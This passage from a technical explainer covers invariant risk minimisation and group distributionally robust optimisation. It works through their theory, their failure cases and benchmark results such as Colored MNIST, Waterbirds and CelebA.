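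A better measure uses the fact that the least-squares residual has an expected product of zero with every feature. The penalty can be the sum of the squares of these expected products. In the example, the residual Y − X1 is the noise N, and its expected products with the two features are 0 and c. The penalty is therefore c², which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

The algorithm could still make the penalty tiny without changing the predictor, because halving every feature and doubling w leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the products. Fixing w in advance prevents this. Any nonzero w works, because Φ can adjust to it. Even (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every feature except the first, is allowed, so Φ can output a single number, the prediction f(X) itself, with w fixed at 1.

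For linear predictors with coefficients β and a convex loss, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this simplification loses nothing. Some linear representation has a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment and gives the coefficients β exactly when

β′∇R(β, e) = 0 in every environment e,

where ∇R is the gradient of the risk. In other words, multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor cannot lower the risk anywhere. For other models and losses, the derivative of the risk with respect to w does the same job, which gives IRMv1:

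**minimise Σₑ [R(f, e) + λ(d/dw R(w·f, e) at w = 1)²].**

Training changes only f, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For squared error, the derivative is −2E[f(X)(Y − f(X))]. EILLS checks the residual against each variable it uses, whereas IRMv1 checks it only against the prediction. IRMv1 therefore needs little computation for a network with thousands of inputs, but its check is weaker. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give cases where a predictor passes this check without being invariant.

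In practice, each step estimates the derivative from a small batch of data, and squaring a noisy estimate makes the penalty too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying estimates from two separate batches. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which uses IRMv1 as a baseline for finding directions that correspond to concepts in language models, does the same with even- and odd-numbered examples.

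Another approach keeps the original definition and allows nonlinear classifiers. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average of these classifiers. They update the classifiers in turn, each time to lower the average's risk in that classifier's environment. If the set of allowed classifiers is closed under addition and scaling, changing any one classifier can turn the average into any allowed classifier. So when no classifier can be changed to lower the risk in its own environment, the average must be optimal in every environment.

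### The penalty in the two-variable example

For a linear predictor aX1 + bX2, write c for a + b (a new use of the letter). The expected product of the prediction and the residual is

c(1 − c)v + b(1 − b) − b²t.

Setting this to zero in both environments gives two equations:

- A: c(1 − c) + b − 1.25b² = 0
- B: 2c(1 − c) + b − 2b² = 0

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves 0.5b² − b = 0, so b is 0 or 2. If b is 2, the first equation requires c(1 − c) = 3, which is impossible because c(1 − c) is never more than 0.25. If b is 0, then c is 0 or 1. The only linear predictors with zero penalty in both environments are therefore the zero predictor and X1. Their summed risks are 5 and 2, so IRM selects X1.

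Pooled ERM has a nonzero penalty because its predictions are too small in A and too large in B. Multiplying them by 1.10 would lower the risk in A, and multiplying by 0.95 would lower it in B. With a finite λ, IRMv1 gives a compromise between pooled ERM and X1.

| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled ERM) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 38.0 |
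| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| λ → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The results would be the same if the records held U and W instead of X1 and X2, because the objective depends only on the predictions.

### When does invariance carry over to new environments?

Training can enforce invariance only across the observed environments. Arjovsky gives a simple bound on the risk in the others. Suppose the loss never exceeds C, and the distribution of Y given the features differs by at most δ between any two environments in the larger set (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event). If the expected loss in one environment is at most η at every feature value, the risk in any other is at most η + Cδ. But nobody can measure δ for unobserved environments, so the belief that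 it is small needs some other justification.

The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues provides one. It assumes that Y = Hγ + ε, where γ is the same everywhere and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the hidden features H. The analyst sees d inputs, which are a fixed linear mixture of H and some other variables Z. The variables in Z, such as the symptom, can be related to H and ε in any way, but H must be recoverable from the inputs by a linear formula. The theorem doesn't require a causal diagram, Gaussian data or a particular kind of intervention.

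Suppose a linear representation keeps r independent combinations of the inputs and has an invariant predictor across the training environments. By the theorem, this predictor is also invariant across all the other environments, provided the training environments are in "linear general position". For any choice of coefficients other than those that reproduce Hγ, each training environment gives a vector whose d entries are the expected products of the residual with each input. General position means that there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and that, for every such choice, these vectors span more than d − r dimensions.

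The proof works by counting dimensions. If the invariant predictor had wrong coefficients, its residual would still have a product of zero with every combination that the representation keeps. All the vectors would then lie in the d − r dimensions that the representation discards, which contradicts the condition.

With enough environments, the condition fails only for exceptional values of the inputs' second moments, but having enough environments is harder. With 100 inputs and a representation that keeps ten combinations, the theorem needs more than 100 environments. The two-variable example, with d = 2 and r = 1, needs four. Environments A and B happened to be enough there, but if we swap their values of t, weights of 0.73 on X1 and 0.36 on X2 also have zero penalty, and IRMv1 selects them over X1 alone because their summed risk is lower, at 1.

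Arjovsky also proves that two environments are enough for a family of classification problems in which the input combines a cause of the label with a binary effect of it. The result holds however flexible the representation is, and for almost any two error rates in the effect. But it requires the full conditional mean to match across environments, which IRMv1 does not enforce.

### Invariance as a sign of causation

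Arjovsky and colleagues also connect invariance to causes. They consider every intervention that creates no feedback loops, leaves the mean of Y given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the variance of Y's noise within a finite range. They state that, across all the resulting environments, the mean of Y given its direct causes is the only invariant predictor and the only one with the lowest worst-case risk. Arjovsky stresses that this result needs the full set of interventions, since other predictors, such as those that use a stable effect of Y, can also be invariant under a smaller set.

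"Invariant Risk Minimization" treats invariance as the main feature of causation. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without specifying which causes which, yet it holds in every laboratory. In a photograph, the causal relations are between things in the world, and a learned feature with a stable relation to the label may correspond to one of those things. The approach can therefore be used where nobody can draw a causal diagram. But an invariant relation may not be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, we cannot tell from the gas law alone whether heating a gas will raise its pressure or its volume.

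This account does not easily explain why image classifiers go wrong. People usually label a picture by looking at it, so the probability of "cow" given the whole picture should be the same in every country. ERM with unlimited, varied data and a flexible enough model would then learn the right rule. Arjovsky suspects that real models go wrong because they have more parameters than examples and because training favours simple patterns, such as green texture, over complex ones, such as the shape of a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to help more when the label does not come from the input, such as when a model predicts the result of a biopsy from an X-ray.

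### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated linear data with ten causes and ten effects of the outcome. In all eight variants, including some with hidden confounders and some with mixed-up inputs, IRMv1's coefficients were closer to the true values than those of ERM or ICP.

Their best-known experiment, Colored MNIST, uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Each image is then coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) reports that each training environment has 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels.

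A model that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. A model that uses only the colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
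| Best possible using only the digit | 75 | 75 |

ERM relied mainly on colour, and IRM mostly ignored it. IRM still came out six points below the colour-blind model in the test.

Kamath and colleagues solved a simplified version exactly, with two binary inputs for digit class and colour. With labels of −1 and 1 and squared error, ERM predicts 0.89 when both inputs point to 1. When they disagree, it predicts 0.31 in the direction of the colour. IRM predicts 0.5 in the direction of the digit, whatever the colour. IRMv1 with a very large λ gives the same predictor as IRM in this case, so the improvement on Colored MNIST is expected from the theory.

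The size of the improvement is less certain because of how the settings were chosen. According to *Fishr* (2021), they came from a random search over 50 trials, which gave a λ of about 91,257, applied after 190 training steps. Kamath and colleagues report that the search picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training *and test* environments, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. When they drew settings at random for both methods and used squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss. But the run with the best training objective did notably worse in the test than always predicting zero.

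Validation on held-out training data doesn't solve this problem, because it favours models that use colour. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) chooses λ that way, but only from four values, all at least 10,000, so validation could not select a value that turned the penalty off. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says it is standard for Colored MNIST to choose settings using data from the test environment.

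The timing of the penalty can matter too. *Rich Feature Construction* shows that, in the version with two binary inputs, the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often passes through predictors with a worse objective than either. An algorithm that only takes steps that improve the objective may therefore never reach the invariant solution.

The 2019 Colored MNIST result comes from a task built to have one unstable feature and two environments that reveal it, and more recent tests on text share much of this design. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, added unstable features to book reviews, news articles and film plots in three ways: through the label, a hidden confounder and selective sampling. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. When the test data reversed the added correlation, IRMv1 was more accurate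 than ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was less accurate than ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Its test accuracy tended to rise as the training environments became more different, and it had no advantage when they were identical.

They also used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the typical one for the profession in 99% of cases in one training set, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1.

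The gain was much smaller when the unstable features were actors' names in film reviews, which a language model may already associate with good or bad films. ERM had a test accuracy of 73.9%, and IRMv1 had 74.5% with λ = 10 but 70.4% with λ = 100. The larger penalty reduced the average accuracy loss from a misleading name to 4.9 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM, but it also made the model worse on reviews with no added name.

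## When does invariant risk minimisation fail?

IRM selects X1 in the two-variable example and mostly ignores colour in Colored MNIST, but both are small problems in which two environments reveal the unstable feature. In larger problems, a predictor can use unstable features and still satisfy IRM's constraint, or violate it too slightly for training to detect. IRMv1 also has other flaws.

### Too few environments

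In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a classification model in which the label Y is 1 or −1. Given Y, the stable features are Gaussian with mean Yμ, and both μ and the variance are the same in every environment. The d unstable features are also Gaussian given Y, but their means and variance differ between environments. The analyst sees a transformation of all the features that loses no information, and has unlimited data from E environments.

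In the linear case, if the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of unstable features, d, then under mild conditions any nonzero predictor that satisfies the constraint uses only stable features. If E is at most d and the means of the unstable features are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower training risk than the best predictor without them, so it scores better under IRM's objective.

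To construct this predictor, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a combination of unstable features whose ratio of mean to variance is the same in every training environment. Because the best weight on a Gaussian feature depends only on this ratio, one classifier is optimal in all of these environments, even though it uses unstable features.

For example, take one stable feature with mean Y and two unstable features, all with variance 1. The unstable features have means 2Y and Y in one training environment, and Y and 2Y in the other. Each unstable feature's distribution changes, but their sum has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both environments. In the test environment, the unstable features have means −2Y and −Y.

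| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 98% | 2% |
| Stable feature and the sum | 99% | 7% |

All three rows satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the last one. The middle row illustrates another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues: a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best stable predictor in training. A third training environment in which both unstable features had mean Y would solve the problem, because no combination of the two features would have the same ratio in all three environments. In general, each environment after the first removes one combination, so with 100 unstable features and 10 environments, 91 are left.

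This threshold is easier to meet than the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues, which requires more environments as the number of inputs (pixels, for photographs) increases. But few datasets have more environments than unstable features.

The threshold also depends on whether the stable features have the same distribution in every environment. The two-variable example has one unstable feature, yet two environments were not enough once A and B swapped their values of t, because the variance of X1 differed too. If this variance, v, is the same in both environments, subtracting one penalty condition from the other leaves b² times the difference in t equal to zero. Since t differs, the weight b on the symptom must be zero, so two environments are enough.

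### Nonlinear predictors and distant test data

With nonlinear representations, having enough training environments no longer guarantees that IRM succeeds. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere. For each label in each training environment, they draw a ball around the mean of the unstable features, so that together the balls contain nearly all the training data. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier weights them as ERM would.

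Suppose there are 100 unstable features, each with variance 1. A typical training example lies about 10 units from its mean, and balls of radius 14 around the training means miss at most about four examples in a million. The IRM penalty is therefore so close to zero that an analyst would need an enormous sample to detect the difference. If a test environment's means are 20 units from all the training means, its examples typically lie about 22 units from the nearest training mean, so nearly all fall outside the balls and receive the ERM prediction. If the unstable correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%. Several alternatives to IRM also fail under this construction, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

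The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where the training data lie. The construction would not work in Colored MNIST, where both colours appear in every environment.

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the space of possible environments, ERM or robust optimisation would do just as well as IRM. This is reasonable if the training data cover the possible correlations, but in Colored MNIST they cover only the possible colours, and IRM does much better than ERM.

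Stronger assumptions about how the data arise can restore a guarantee. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) assume that hidden factors generate the inputs through the same mechanism in every environment. Given the label and the environment, the factors must follow a distribution from the general exponential family, a broad class that includes Gaussians and lets the factors depend on one another. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders beyond these factors.

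The method first recovers the hidden factors, up to simple transformations, with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses inputs into a few variables and reconstructs them. It then works out which factors directly cause the label, and finally fits a predictor to those alone. This avoids IRM's two-level problem, because the representation and the classifier no longer have to be learned together. But the analyst cannot inspect the hidden factors, so the assumptions about them are hard to check.

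### Predictors that pass the scalar check

IRMv1 has a separate weakness that more environments may not fix. Its penalty is zero whenever no common scaling factor would improve the predictions, while the original definition requires that *no* function of the features would improve them. Kamath and colleagues show the difference in the version of Colored MNIST with two binary inputs, digit class D and colour C, both coded as 1 or −1 like the label.

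Let D disagree with the label in 10% of cases everywhere. C disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Write m for the average of CY, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in training. For a predictor pD + qC, the penalty is zero if

0.8p + mq − p² − q² − 1.6mpq = 0.

Subtracting one environment's version of this equation from the other's leaves q(1 − 1.6p) = 0, so either q = 0 or p = 0.625. If q = 0, the solutions are the zero predictor and 0.8D, the predictor we want. If p = 0.625, the terms with m cancel and the equation gives q = ±0.33. IRM with the scalar check selects the solution with q = 0.33 because it has the lowest training risk.

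| Predictor | Weight on D | Weight on C | Risk, C wrong in 20% | Risk, C wrong in 25% | Risk, C wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRM, original definition | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRM, scalar check | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

(Kamath and colleagues use half the squared error. They print 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but the predictor they report gives 0.30, or 0.61 on the scale used here.)

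The scalar version relies on colour more than ERM does. Raising λ makes this worse, because it moves the solution from ERM towards the last row. Adding environments doesn't help if colour is wrong in less than about 29% of cases on average, because the condition no longer depends on m. The original definition excludes this predictor because the predictor gives a different output for each combination of D and C. When D is 1 and C is −1, for instance, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so no single function of the output can be best in both.

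The damage is limited, though. All three predictors have the same sign as D, so they classify equally well and differ only in their confidence. The extra solutions also exist only if D is wrong in less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of cases, so they don't arise in the original Colored MNIST, where D is wrong in 25% of cases. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the new percentages, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in networks that processed the digit and the colour separately.

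Ahuja and colleagues propose a game version of invariant risk minimisation that averages one classifier per environment and avoids the scalar check. They also prove that, under some conditions, using the raw inputs as the representation loses none of the invariant predictors.

The game used by Ahuja and colleagues is hard to bring to an equilibrium. On coloured images of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75%. In the high phase, the average classifier relied on colour. Updates from the environment with the weaker colour correlation then reduced this reliance, and updates from the other environment restored it. Ahuja and colleagues stop training in a low phase, using a threshold they choose by looking at the accuracy curve, which assumes that the more accurate phase is the misleading one. On Colored MNIST, their test accuracy was 59.9% with a standard deviation of 2.7,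 against 62.8% and 9.6 for their runs of IRM, so the game was more consistent but no more accurate. As Lu and colleagues note, the game's nonlinear theory covers only the training environments, so it does not answer the objections of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

### When the constraint is right but the choice is wrong

Even under the original definition, IRM can choose badly among several invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two inputs, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label given either input alone is 0.3 times that input, so each input gives an invariant predictor.

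The first input has the same distribution in every environment, and the predictor that uses it has a risk of 0.94. The second input is zero more often in some environments than in others. The predictor that uses it has a risk of 0.94 + 0.18θ, where θ describes the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the predictor that uses the second input. As θ approaches 1/3, that predictor's risk approaches 1, and it becomes no better than always predicting zero.

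Requiring the features to have the same distribution everywhere would prevent this mistake, but it would also exclude X1 in the two-variable example. The numerical loss is small here, but the example shows that a stable relation does not imply a stable risk.

### How many environments are enough?

When invariant risk minimisation fails depends on how we assume environments vary. Kamath and colleagues consider environments that lie along a continuous path. Only the error rate of the colour changes along the first quarter of the path, and only the error rate of the digit class changes after that. Even with infinitely many environments from the first quarter, we could not tell that the relation between digit and label will change later.

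Kamath and colleagues get a much better result if the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters. The values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, almost any two environments are then enough to find all the predictors that are invariant under the original definition. This doesn't contradict the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which is for continuous inputs. For continuous inputs, and for the scalar check, Kamath and colleagues need training environments that fill a region of the parameter space.

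*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives a condition for polynomial models under which the required number of environments grows in proportion to nᵖ, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial. A quadratic model with 100 inputs would need on the order of 10,000 environments, so the theorem is of little practical use unless there are few inputs.

### Sampling error

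Correlations measured in a finite dataset differ a little from the true ones, so usually no useful predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which the digit class disagrees with the label in 25% of cases and the colour disagrees with it in 10%, 20% and 30%. IRM finds the predictor that uses only the digit. When they change these percentages by at most half a point, as sampling might, the version with the scalar check predicts zero for every input.

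IRMv1 tolerates such errors if λ is moderate, but its solution suddenly drops to zero as λ grows. A larger sample allows a larger λ, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how much data the two approaches need. It starts with covariate shift, where the inputs change between environments but the average outcome given all the inputs does not. ERM and IRM then have the same solution with unlimited data. Let h be the number of candidate predictors, L a bound on the loss, ν the extra risk we are willing to accept and δ the permitted probability of failure. These sample sizes are sufficient:

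- ERM: (8L²/ν²) log(2h/δ)
- IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4h/δ) and (16K⁴/ε²) log(2/δ)

K bounds the derivative in the IRM penalty, and ε is the largest penalty that counts as invariant. With a million candidates, L = K = 1, ν = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. IRM needs only slightly more examples in this setting, but it has no advantage over ERM.

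When hidden confounders or effects of the outcome make some features unstable, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) stays biased however much data it has. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) gets within √ε of the right coefficients with (16K⁴/ε²) log(2h/δ) examples if the model is linear or polynomial and the environments vary enough. The theorem that gives this bound also excludes candidates close to the zero predictor, so it does not cover the collapse that Kamath and colleagues found.

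The experiments used four versions of the coloured digits, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. One version created the colour correlation by selecting images, which leaves the relation between image and label unchanged, and neither IRM nor ERM was clearly better on it. IRM did better on the other three. But when the colour correlation came only from a confounder, IRM's error rate was still 45%, barely better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

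### When the stable features determine the label

The version with selected images is like most human-labelled data because colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows why IRM can fail on such data.

Suppose the label equals a stable feature S, which is 0 or 1, and an unstable feature U usually agrees with S. The rule that predicts 1 if S + 0.9U is greater than 0.95 makes no mistakes in any training environment, whatever the correlation between S and U. It is therefore optimal in all of them and satisfies IRM's constraint for classification error. Adding more environments of this type, even infinitely many, does not rule it out. But if U can be 3 in a new environment, the rule wrongly predicts 1 when U is 3 and S is 0.

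Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed if the training data cover every combination of stable and unstable values that can occur later. Both can fail if new environments contain new values of the unstable features. New values of the stable features are a worse problem, because when the training data leave a gap between the two classes, many boundaries fit through it, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the right answer for test cases inside the gap. Linear regression does not have this problem, because enough variation in one range determines the slope everywhere.

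Their remedy for new unstable values is an information bottleneck, which favours predictors that keep as little information about the input as possible. If S is 1 half the time and U agrees with it 90% of the time, S alone carries 1 bit of information and the pair carries 1.47 bits. U alone also carries 1 bit, but predicting from it leads to mistakes. S is therefore the most compressed representation that avoids mistakes. In practice, the method adds a multiple of the variance of the predictions to the IRMv1 objective, because reducing the variance lowers the upper bound on the amount of information.

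Compression cannot replace invariance, because a model trained with the bottleneck alone would rely on an unstable feature if that feature were simpler than several stable features together and predicted the label more accurately. Combining the bottleneck with invariance has guarantees when the stable features contain all the available information about the label and, in linear regression, also when they don't.

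The simulations only partly support the idea. In a classification task where the stable features determined the label, with three environments, ERM had an error rate of 42% and IRM 45%. Adding the bottleneck to either reduced the error to zero. With six environments, ERM with the bottleneck had an error rate of 2%, but IRM with the bottleneck had 43%. Balancing two penalties seems to make the combined method hard to tune.

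### When a large network makes the penalty vanish

Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes the IRMv1 penalty ineffective. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the summed training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in the penalty is at most 2Lδ in every environment. L limits how fast the derivative can change as the predictions are rescaled. This is because, if the derivative has size g, some rescaling would lower the risk by at least g²/(2L). The risk cannot fall below zero, so g² is at most 2L times the risk.

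A network that memorises every training label has zero penalty, whatever features it uses. Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because it multiplies zero. Earlier remedies include pruning the network so that it can't fit the data as closely.

Yoshida and Slavakis try instead to make the training environments more varied without collecting new data. They first change the IRMv1 penalty, which averages the derivative over an environment and then squares it. They square the derivative for each example and then average. The new penalty is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the penalties from several environments is the penalty for a mixture of those environments. Allowing negative weights extrapolates beyond the training data. With two environments and a lowest permitted weight of −1, the method uses twice the larger penalty minus the smaller one. A second version adds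 the variance of the penalties across environments to their sum.

In the two-variable example, the new penalty for the invariant predictor, which uses X1 alone, is 4v (if the noise is Gaussian, or just independent with variance 1). This is 4 in A and 8 in B. The penalty is zero for the useless predictor that always returns zero, so a large λ pushes the solution towards that predictor and away from the invariant one. The new penalty also still vanishes when a network fits every example exactly, so it can help only before training reaches that point.

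Yoshida and Slavakis tested the method on simulated chains with five causes and five effects of the outcome. The table gives the average squared error in the weights, whose true values are 1 for the causes and 0 for the effects. The extrapolated version is the one with negative weights.

| Noise levels in the two environments | Causes, IRMv1 | Causes, extrapolated | Effects, IRMv1 | Effects, extrapolated |
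|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Extrapolation helped most in the middle row. When the environments were most alike, both methods did poorly, given that setting all the weights on the causes to zero would give an error of 1. On Colored MNIST with a large network, the ordinary IRMv1 penalty fell almost to zero late in training, yet both new versions had test accuracy two to three percentage points higher than ordinary IRMv1.

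## How does group-based robust optimisation work?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk over a list of known groups. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, it does not need environments that reveal which relations are stable, because it does not try to identify them. It is a form of DRO, which minimises the largest risk over a chosen perturbation class. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, point out that causal methods with worst-case guarantees also fit this description. These methods differ from other forms of DRO in how they choose the class.

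### A ball or a list of groups

The classical choice is a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. If the distance is an f-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, the ball consists of reweighted versions of the training distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so its ball also contains distributions in which the data values have changed slightly.

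A ball requires no knowledge of groups, but it has to be large to include a realistic shift, and a large ball also includes many implausible ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that this can make a model too pessimistic. They use group DRO instead, whose perturbation class contains all mixtures of m known groups:

Q = q₁P₁ + … + qₘPₘ,

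where P₁ to Pₘ are the distributions of the groups, and the weights q are nonnegative and add up to 1. Such a mixture can be far from the training distribution, but only the proportions of the groups can change.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

The risk under a mixture is the weighted average of the risks in the groups. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when all the weight is on the worst group. So although the class contains infinitely many mixtures, the analyst only has to minimise the largest of m numbers:

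**minimise max(R(f, P₁), …, R(f, Pₘ)) over f.**

In the two-variable example, the groups are environments A and B. For a predictor aX1 + bX2, the risk in B exceeds the risk in A by (1 − a − b)² + 0.75b², which is never negative. B is therefore the worst group for every linear predictor, and group DRO amounts to least squares on B alone. The solution is a = b = 0.5. Its risk is 0.31 in A and 0.50 in B, compared with 0.24 and 0.53 for pooled ERM. The guarantee does not cover the test environment, which is not a mixture of A and B.

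### Raising the weight of the worst group

In larger problems, nobody knows in advance which group will be worst, and the answer can change during training. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on that example, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
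3. Take a gradient step to reduce the loss on that example, with a step size proportional to the group's new weight.

η controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose we start from pooled ERM in the two-variable example, with a weight of 0.5 on each group, and update both weights using the exact risks and η = 1. The weights become 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B, and the best predictor for these weights has b = 0.60 instead of 0.615. B's risk stays higher, so its weight keeps growing towards 1 and b falls towards 0.5.

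An earlier algorithm switched at each step to the group with the highest average loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They prove that, for convex losses, the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. Training with this version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Weighted ERM with weights chosen in advance cannot generally replace the algorithm. For convex losses, suitable weights exist (0 for A and 1 for B in the example), but finding them requires solving the robust problem. For non-convex losses, they may not exist. In one counterexample from the same paper, the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.

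### Birds, hair colour and negation

Sagawa and colleagues formed groups by combining the label with an attribute that they expected to be an unstable feature. They used three datasets:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of waterbirds and landbirds, pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of cases. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities with blond or dark hair, and the attribute is gender. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
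- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which is common among contradictions. The smallest group is 1,521 implied sentences with a negation.

Because the label helps define the groups, mixtures of the groups can weaken or even reverse the correlation between label and attribute. The algorithm needs the group of every training example, but the trained model can make predictions without it.

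The models were standard networks at the time, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. With the usual settings and long training, group DRO often improved little on ERM. Accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with both methods on CelebA, and on MultiNLI it was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ERM. Waterbirds was the only dataset with a clear gain, from 60.0% with ERM to 76.9% with group DRO.

This happens because these networks can fit almost every training example, including those in the rarest group. Once all the losses are near zero, a model that minimises the average loss also minimises the highest group loss. The network then does badly on new data from the rare groups because it has memorised their few training examples.

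The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data so closely. For the image models, Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on large network weights 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. A model then has to make some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall in. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on training images and 21.3% on test images. Group DRO's was 97.5% and 84.6%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it also worked on MultiNLI, where stronger penalties did not help.

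Small groups are easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.03 to that of the largest group. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

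The table gives their test accuracies after tuning. "Upweighting" means sampling all groups equally often during ordinary training.

| Dataset | ERM, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | Upweighting, average (%) | Upweighting, worst group (%) | Group DRO, average (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
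| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Compared with ERM, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by at most 3.5 points. The Waterbirds result somewhat overstates how well group DRO would do in practice, because the validation images had balanced backgrounds, which made good settings easier to find.

The groups do not have to be exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm was given gender and 37.8% for ERM.

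### Simple balancing comes close

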